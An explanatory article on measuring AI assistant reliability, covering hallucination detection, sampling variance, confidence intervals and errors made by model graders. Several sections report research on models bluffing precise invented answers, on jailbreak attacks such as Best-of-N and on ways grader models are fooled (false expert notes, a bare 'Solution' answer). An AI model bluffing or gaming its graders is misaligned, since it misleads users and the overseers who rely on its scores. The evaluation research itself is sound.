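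The team also tested each candidate four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a candidate as a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 seeds, and the final exam covers 20 of the 23 abilities.

Because the exam was built from known failures, its absolute scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on simple questions in general. If a model failed 3% of the exam's prompts, the shoe shop couldn't conclude that the model would fail 3% of its customers' easy questions. The true rate could well be much lower, although the shop's questions might be difficult in ways the exam doesn't cover.

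The filter is less strict than it may sound. If all five models had a 3% chance of error on each answer to a question, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong 46% of the time. The exam therefore probably contains some questions that models consistently find hard and others that one model happened to get wrong once.

Comparisons between models are less affected by how the questions were selected, since all the models face the same prompts, but they may not be entirely fair. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a new model inherits weaknesses from its predecessors, a question chosen because Claude Opus 4.7 failed it may be harder for Claude Fable 5.2 than for a rival. This could explain a little of OpenAI's lead. The gap between a model's single-attempt score and its family score is also informative, but its size applies only to this set of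 questions.

People were not perfect on the exam either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models score higher than that under the same condition. A company choosing between a model and an employee should therefore not assume the employee would get a perfect score.

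#### Errors in reading images

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 31% of wrong answers involved a mistaken position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved a miscount of objects. Images appear in 58% of the exam's prompts (316 of 544), which doesn't fully explain the high share of visual errors.

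Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that a model can correct an arithmetic slip by checking the numbers in the text, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning builds on the same misreading.

These results are fairly reassuring for an assistant that handles only text. They are less reassuring if the shop asks customers to send photographs of damaged shoes and lets the assistant decide who gets a refund. The assistant might accept one photograph of a split sole and reject another taken from a slightly different angle, and giving it more time to reason might not help.

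### Why an invented answer is hard to notice

When the shop's order database is down, its software returns an error message that another program can detect, count and report to an engineer. But if the assistant invents a 60-day return period, the server records a successful reply. The invented answer has the same grammar and tone as a correct one because the model produces both by choosing likely tokens.

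Specific details make an invented answer more convincing. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be precise, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Readers tend to take precision as a sign of knowledge because someone who gives an exact date has usually looked it up. The customer asked because they didn't know the answer, so they may find out it was wrong only when the shop refuses to take the shoes back.

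Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training text or the outside world. Intrinsic hallucinations are easier to catch because they can be checked against the prompt alone. Anyone can spot a miscount of the letters in "DEEPSEEK", for example. If the shop's software puts the right help page into the prompt and the assistant misstates it, a second program can compare the two. A false birthday is extrinsic, so catching it requires an outside source.

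### What repeated sampling can reveal

Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to look for guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so a reader could tell that at least two were false without knowing the real one. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that extend this idea, detecting hallucinations by checking whether answers to related questions disagree.

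The method works when a model spreads its probability over many answers, but fails when the model puts most of it on a single wrong one. The table gives invented examples, with five independent answers to each question.

| What the model does | Chance that all five answers agree |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer 98% of the time | 90% |
| Picks one of 365 dates at random | almost zero |
| Picks one of two wrong numbers at random | 6% |
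| Gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time | 90% |

Repeated answers are just as likely to agree on a settled error as on the correct answer. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either. In the ten trials on "DEEPSEEK", every answer was 2 or 3, both wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

At temperature zero, a model may give the same answer five times even if its top token has a probability of only 30%, so a tester who wants to expose guesses has to sample at a higher temperature. The tester must then compare the answers by meaning, because "30 days" and "a month or so" differ as text but may amount to the same advice, while "30 days" and "60 days" look almost alike but mean different things.

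The most common answer may be correct even when the samples disagree. A model that gives the correct return period 80% of the time will give it in all five samples only 33% of the time. If the shop discarded the answer whenever the samples disagreed, it would lose many correct ones. It could instead send those questions to staff, which takes longer but avoids giving customers a false answer.

Varying the question can expose errors that repetition misses. The assistant might say "60 days" every time a customer asks how long the return period is, yet correctly refuse a return when another customer gives a purchase date 45 days ago. The contradiction shows that one of the replies is wrong. But a model that has thoroughly learned the wrong period will apply it to every version of the question, and the shop will find the error only by checking the answers against its returns policy.

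## How inconsistency distorts a quality score

The shoe shop's score of 90% could come from a steady assistant that always fails the same tenth of questions, or from an erratic one that fails any question one time in ten. Pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row on the same question, is 90% for the steady assistant and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the erratic one.

Outcome consistency measures the same difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)² for each question, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results. A question contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

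| | Average score | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady assistant | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Erratic assistant | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |

An assistant that failed every question every time would also get 1.00, so outcome consistency means little without the average score. Having few runs per question also inflates outcome consistency. With five runs per question, the erratic assistant would get about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because it would happen to succeed on most questions all five times.

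### What an average can hide

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 on 57.4%, a gap well within the margin of error. But Astra completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3, a difference that a company comparing only average scores would miss.

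Averages also hide changes from one run to the next, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares agents' recorded scores with new runs of the same 50 tasks. Depending on the agent, scores varied on 18% to 46% of tasks, but the average change over all tasks was at most 0.03 for any model. The share of tasks that varied was itself hard to measure. For Sonnet, it was 46% on the 50 tasks but 25% in a separate set of repeats on 87 tasks.

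Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, found the same cancelling in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Different settings gave almost the same accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

### Two sources of error in a score

An assistant's test score differs from its true average for two reasons. The shop may have picked unusually easy or hard questions, and the assistant may have answered them better or worse than it usually would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the two.

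Let $p_i$ be the assistant's chance of success on question $i$. If it answers that question $K$ times, the share of successes varies around $p_i$ with a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The chances $p_i$ also differ from question to question. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen questions divides both kinds of variance by $n$, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

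where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance within a question. More questions shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the one on the right.

When answers are graded as good or bad, the variance between questions and the variance between repeated runs of the same question add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. At an average score of 90%, the total is 0.09. If a steady assistant always answers the same 90% of questions well and the rest badly, all of its variance is between questions. If an erratic assistant has a 90% chance of answering each question well, all of its variance is between runs. Evaluators can't tell the two apart by running each question once, because the total variance is the same.

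A real assistant would fall somewhere in the middle, perhaps with 0.06 between questions and 0.03 within them. The square root of the score's variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true average:

| Test | Answers to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 run each | 500 | 1.34 points |
| 500 questions, 10 runs each | 5,000 | 1.12 points |
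| 500 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.10 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the shop's single run of 500 questions gives a range of 87.4% to 92.6%. Doubling the number of questions narrows this range more than repeating the same 500 any number of times, and it takes 1,000 answers, compared with 5,000 for ten runs.

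These figures apply if the shop wants to estimate answer quality on questions customers haven't asked yet. If it cares only about the 500 questions in the test, the choice of questions adds no error, and the standard error is 0.77 points with one run and 0.24 with ten.

A common mistake is to treat the 5,000 answers from ten runs of 500 questions as answers to 5,000 independent questions. The resulting standard error of 0.42 points understates the uncertainty in the score for new questions and overstates it for the original 500.

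Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance after one run is unchanged, and repeating the run can no longer reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average score, so Miller advises testing a model at the temperature at which it will run.

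### How much repeated runs help

The benefit of repetition depends on the ratio of the two variances. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, 15,840 runs in total. LeetCode's own checks determined which programs passed.

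Unlimited repetition divides the variance of a score by $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, this factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. The width of a confidence interval is divided by the square root of this factor, so repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the shop's example, the limit is 18%. Repetition helped so little because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems.

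Zhou and colleagues also show that treating all the runs as independent made intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the original 99. With correct intervals, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

Repeats make more sense when questions are expensive to write and check. If a new question costs $c_p$ and each run costs $c_g$, the number of runs that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget is

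$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

Given the shop's variances, five runs per question would be best if a new question cost 50 times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues think a stronger reason to repeat runs is that a single run cannot show how inconsistent a model is. They recommend piloting with two or three runs per question, then spending the rest of the budget on new questions.

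Repeated runs may help more on other tests. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature at 0.3 where the provider allowed it, which limits random variation, and few of their problems were moderately difficult for the models. In Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half.

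### Comparing two models

A company often wants to know which of two models is better, and it can usually find out more precisely than it can measure either one alone. If both models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect disappears from the difference. In symbols,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. A paired comparison accounts for it by calculating the difference between the models' scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences.

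Suppose the shop's current assistant gets 450 of the 500 questions right and a new version gets 460. If the shop treats the scores as separate measurements, the new version leads by 2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 5.5, so the lead could easily be chance. But when the shop compares the answers question by question, it sees that the new version corrected 15 mistakes and introduced five. The interval for the lead narrows to 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the new version is probably better.

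Repeated runs can also help more in a comparison of two models than for a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. Once the questions' shared difficulty had cancelled out, variation within questions was usually larger than variation between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of 11 points to reach the usual standard of significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

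This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who mainly measured how precisely a test can score one model. The temperature may also matter. On another programming test, Wang found that most of the variation was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2.

A formula from Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference:

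$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between questions of the difference in the models' chances of success, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances within questions. If both versions of the shop's assistant have the variances in the earlier example, and their chances of success correlate at 0.8, then $\omega^2$ is 0.024. To detect a 2-point difference, the shop needs about 1,650 questions with one run each, or about 590 with ten. Ten runs cut the number of questions by almost two thirds, even though they barely improved the precision of a single assistant's score.

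### Questions that come in groups

These calculations are valid only if the shop chose its questions independently. But it might write 100 questions and add four rewordings of each to reach 500. If the assistant always succeeds on all five versions of a question or fails on all five, the test has only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 3 points instead of 1.34.

The versions usually agree only partly. For groups of $m$ questions whose results have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 2.3 points. Repeated runs of one question also form a group, so it is wrong to count them as new questions.

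Statisticians handle groups of unequal size with clustered standard errors, which account for how much results within each group vary together. Miller applied them to Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On another reading test the correction was only 10%, so a company can't assume a standard adjustment and has to record which questions belong together.

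### Small tests

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent results follow a bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval works badly on small tests. They simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

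A perfect score makes the problem obvious. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The extra terms pull the interval towards 50% and keep it from collapsing. They fade as $n$ grows.

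| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 450 of 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |

A Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results, does about as well. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for small tests that group related questions or compare two models on the same questions, because the clustered and paired versions of the usual interval are also too narrow for tests that small. Miller uses the central limit theorem, but for tests with many questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The two approaches give nearly the same answer at that size. The choice matters much more for the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests teams start with.

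### How rankings reverse by chance

Suppose two erratic assistants have true averages of 90% and 91%. On a single run of 500 questions, the worse one will get the higher score about 28% of the time. With five runs per question, this falls to about 11%. Repetition helps a lot here because all the variation is between answers to the same question. Two steady assistants would rank in the same order on every run, but a different set of 500 questions might reverse that order.

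Counting wins across several tests can also mislead. In Miller's example of two invented models, Dreadnought beats Galleon by 3.1 points on a programming test and 2.7 points on a multilingual mathematics test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on another mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead, on a test with 5,000 questions, is a clear difference. The programming test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test has 250, each asked in ten languages, so the confidence intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

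A similar reversal happened with a real system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared it with a simpler system on 100 questions, generating the answers three times. On a correctness scale from 0 to 2, their system led by 0.06, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20. When they replaced the language model inside both systems, their system trailed by 0.12. A change in grading also turned the lead into a tiny deficit. However, its answers scored 0.23 points higher on completeness, with an interval well above zero. Readers who saw only the first correctness score might have credited the system with an advantage it didn't have.

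### Reliability and accuracy over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether inconsistency is disappearing as models improve, in which case companies could wait for better ones. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 general assistant tasks in GAIA, such as finding information on the web, and the airline part of *τ-bench*, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

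They scored each model on their four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How similar the outcomes, actions and costs were across five runs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matched its results |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the consequences were |

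To test robustness, for example, the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail and divided the agent's accuracy under those faults by its ordinary accuracy. To test predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was and deducted the square of its error. An agent that failed a task lost 0.81 of a point if it had reported 90% confidence and 0.36 if it had reported 60%. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

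Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA, where the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most models handled tool faults well, but several did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded.

The separate scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* show that progress stalled on consistency. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks and another on only 27.6%, but their consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.76. Their predictability scores differed much more, at 0.81 and 0.59. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

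The overall score may make progress look slower than it was. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to rise, since it was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents. The finding of slow progress is stronger for consistency, which mostly didn't improve even though it had room to.

The study is also limited by its use of one harness for each set of tasks and a language model to judge safety. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. At 80% accuracy on 26 tasks, the standard error of a single run is almost 8 percentage points, and more runs reduce only the part that comes from random variation between runs. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher temperature.

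The measurements also had two faults in an early version. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that hosted them, and the formula for outcome consistency scored every task with mixed results as zero. Princeton corrected both before final publication and reports that the general trend held.

### Will better models be enough?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and at an average success rate of $a$, outcome consistency cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency becomes less independent as accuracy rises.

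There is some evidence for the objection. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents were poor judges of their own work, with an average success rate of 93% and an average stated confidence of only 32%. If a company had staff review every low-confidence result, they would check a lot of correct work.

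Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make reliability irrelevant, but say agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Until agents reach it, two models with the same accuracy can need very different handling, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. In an essay on the study, they estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. With 100,000 questions a day, the shoe shop's model would give 100 bad answers a day at 99.9% and one at 99.999%. They doubted that language models were on course to reach that range. Models have improved since, but even GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam falls short of 99.9%.

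They also acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They can't confirm this from their data, since no agent they tested had reached that range.

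Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that each company weight the measures to suit its product or leave some out. The shoe shop might want its assistant to recommend different boots to two customers who both ask for gift ideas, but give both the same return period.

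## How the grader adds errors of its own

The calculations so far treated every grade as correct. But the shoe shop's grader marked 450 answers good and 50 bad, and some of those grades may be wrong.

A program can grade an answer reliably when there are few ways to be correct, but a customer-service answer can be correct in many ways. "You have 30 days", "up to a month" and "until 14 March" may all be correct, and a program that looks for "30 days" rejects the last two. People can judge such answers, but reading thousands of them after every change to the assistant is slow and expensive, so companies mostly use another language model. Anthropic describes model graders as flexible and easy to scale, but notes that they cost more than programs, give varying verdicts and need calibration against people.

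### From rubric to score

Grading with a language model takes four steps. The company writes a rubric defining what counts as a good answer. Software puts the rubric and the assistant's output into a prompt. The grader returns a verdict, such as "good" or "bad" or a choice between two answers. Software then combines the verdicts into a score.

A grader can miss a fault because its rubric has no category for it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its grader scored test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. People who read the transcripts found 30 recurring kinds of fault, half of which fitted none of these categories. For example, the assistant lost track of what was in the cart or placed orders that the customer hadn't clearly confirmed.

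The grader often described such faults in its notes. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step, but it scored 113 of them under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail gate then ignored the quality scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, so the company would have seen a failure rate of zero, while people confirmed 23 defects. This result comes from one company's product and reflects poor pipeline design more than the limits of language models as graders.

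A grade can also depend on what the grader reads alongside the output. When Khoeurn and colleagues removed a record of their system's internal checks from the grading prompt, some grades changed even though the answers were identical.

### Verdicts that depend on more than the answer

Graders are language models, so their verdicts vary from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders ten times each on the same answers at temperature zero. On a set of 500 prompts where the grader picks the better of two answers, the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the main grader's noise cancelled out when Ayyagari ranked ten models by their scores, and the same models filled the top places in every run. With the noisier graders, about half of all pairs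 of runs differed in their top three or top five.

Consistent verdicts can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. A grader with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, favoured one position about 69% of the time. Qwen's verdicts were almost identical on repeated runs, so repeating them would not have exposed the bias.

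Newer models do better on average, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position barely affects models that reason at length before answering, though it tested multiple-choice questions and document searches instead of grading. In the data from Norman and colleagues, two such models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, were still 8 and 9 points away from an even split. Long answers seem to make the bias worse. In one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs by picking the same position in both orders.

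Studies from 2023 also found that graders strongly preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. However, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test that included several older and smaller graders, examined pairs of answers that people had rated as ties. When graders picked a winner anyway, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Both results can be true if quality decides most comparisons and length influences the close ones. A team comparing two similar versions of its assistant will have many close comparisons.

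A remark in the prompt can outweigh evidence that the grader has gathered itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four graders that could use tools to check an agent's work. They recorded each grader's usual verdict, then added a false note in which a "domain expert" had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the task. In one case, the grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still gave the agent a failing grade. For the two Claude graders, 67% and 75% of the overturned verdicts followed this pattern, in which the grader reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

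A grader's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its judgement. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

### Grading outputs produced under attack

Graders that look for harmful content usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets, but attacks can produce stranger text than those sets contain, such as instructions hidden in a story or half-garbled replies.

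In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either directly or with one of four attacks. An initial grader flagged outputs as harmful, but people who labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a selection that was half harmful and half harmless. One grader was right on 45% of one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of another's.

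These errors can make a weak attack look strong. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the output a grader rates most harmful, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison it seemed the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed.

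The near-chance accuracy probably exaggerates how inaccurate graders are in a typical test. One grader had already flagged every labelled output, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. It also left out any harmful outputs that grader had missed, so the study couldn't count them.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found that graders can miss many successful attacks. Eight graders labelled the same 900 responses to attacks as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance, meaning the attack had worked, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. On 900 responses from another model, the small grader Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance, while a larger reference grader found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78% of the responses because most were clear refusals.

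The rubric helps explain the misses. It listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, and many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions in those forms. The small graders seem to have reacted to the form and overlooked the instructions. In the first set, Llama-3.1-8B missed all 26 answers written as fiction that the reference grader counted as compliance.

An output can also mislead a grader more directly, because it sits in the same prompt as the rubric. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) cites earlier work in which an answer of just the word "Solution" could pass. The paper proposes presenting the output to the grader as the result of a tool call, to separate it from the instructions.

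### Correcting the failure rate

A company can correct the measured failure rate for its grader's mistakes if it knows the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags) and specificity (the share of good outputs it passes).

Let $t$ be the true failure rate. The grader flags some of the bad outputs correctly and some of the good ones by mistake, so

$$\text{observed rate} = t \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-t)(1-\text{specificity})$$

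Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% flags 5% of outputs. The true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the grades would be:

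| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Good outputs | 293 | 9,477 | 9,770 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 500 flagged outputs, 293 (59%) are false alarms. The grader wrongly flags only 3% of good outputs, but there are over 40 times as many good outputs as bad ones.

These error rates are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when it judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar.

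Correcting for the grader's errors can raise or lower the observed failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For the grader in the example, that rate is 23%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23%, and too low when it is above. If the shoe shop had used this grader, its observed rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%.

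### When failures are rarer than false alarms

With the same grader, an assistant that never fails would still have an observed failure rate of 3%. For an assistant that fails once in 1,000 answers, the observed rate is 3.09%, and 97% of the flagged answers are good. For one that fails twice in 1,000, the observed rate is 3.17%. The shop could halve its failures and the observed rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in any test of ordinary size.

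The formula can't fix this, because its result depends heavily on specificity, which the shop has to estimate. Suppose the grader passes 194 of 200 answers that people have checked and found good. The estimated specificity is 97%, as in the example, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. With an observed failure rate of 5%, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 4.1%, even if the other figures are exact.

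The corrected rate can be negative. An observed rate of 2% would give −1.1%, because the grader flagged fewer outputs than we would expect from its estimated false alarm rate alone. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at zero in such cases. A corrected rate of zero therefore doesn't show that the assistant never fails.

The correction is also unreliable when the grader is poor. If a grader is right 55% of the time on an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1. The formula then divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can widen sharply in this situation. If a grader flags nothing, which was nearly true of the gate on the coffee brand's assistant, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is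 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### What the remedies cost

The correction requires people to label a fairly large sample of answers. At a failure rate of 2.3%, 200 randomly chosen answers would contain only about five bad ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list the lack of manual checks among the common problems in safety testing. People also disagree about labels. In Bin Safi's study, two people gave the same label to 85% of responses in one set and 79% in another.

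A company should measure sensitivity and specificity separately, because overall agreement can be high even when the grader is useless. If 2.3% of answers are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 97.7% of the time. The company must also measure both figures on outputs like those in the test, because a grader calibrated on ordinary customer questions may have quite different error rates on the outputs of a red-team exercise.

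People who label answers to correct a grader's estimate of the failure rate could instead use those labels to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods. On a benchmark where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven graders was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By the same criterion, the grader in the worked example isn't accurate enough either, however many answers it grades. It would still help find faults, since a person who read the 500 outputs it flagged would find 207 of the 230 bad ones without reading all 10,000.

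Using several graders costs less than using people and can show which conclusions depend on the choice of grader. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings between pairs of models. Twelve held in every run of the main grader, but only eight did so with every grader that tested them. Agreement among graders is weaker evidence because they can share blind spots. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three graders were all wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too.

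Other fixes deal with one bias at a time. Showing each pair of answers in both orders exposes a preference for position but doubles the number of verdicts needed. Brown and colleagues added a line telling the grader not to defer to earlier reviews. The false note then overturned 5% of the grader's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But when the grader's own verdict was wrong, a note with the opposite verdict corrected it only 12% of the time, down from 30%.

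Where the task allows, a program can avoid these problems by checking the result directly. The shop's program can compare each refund with the order and give the same verdict every time, whatever the assistant wrote. But programs can reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure. A program also can't easily tell whether the assistant explained a refused refund clearly, so the shop would still need a person or a language model to grade that.

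## How crafted inputs make a model fail

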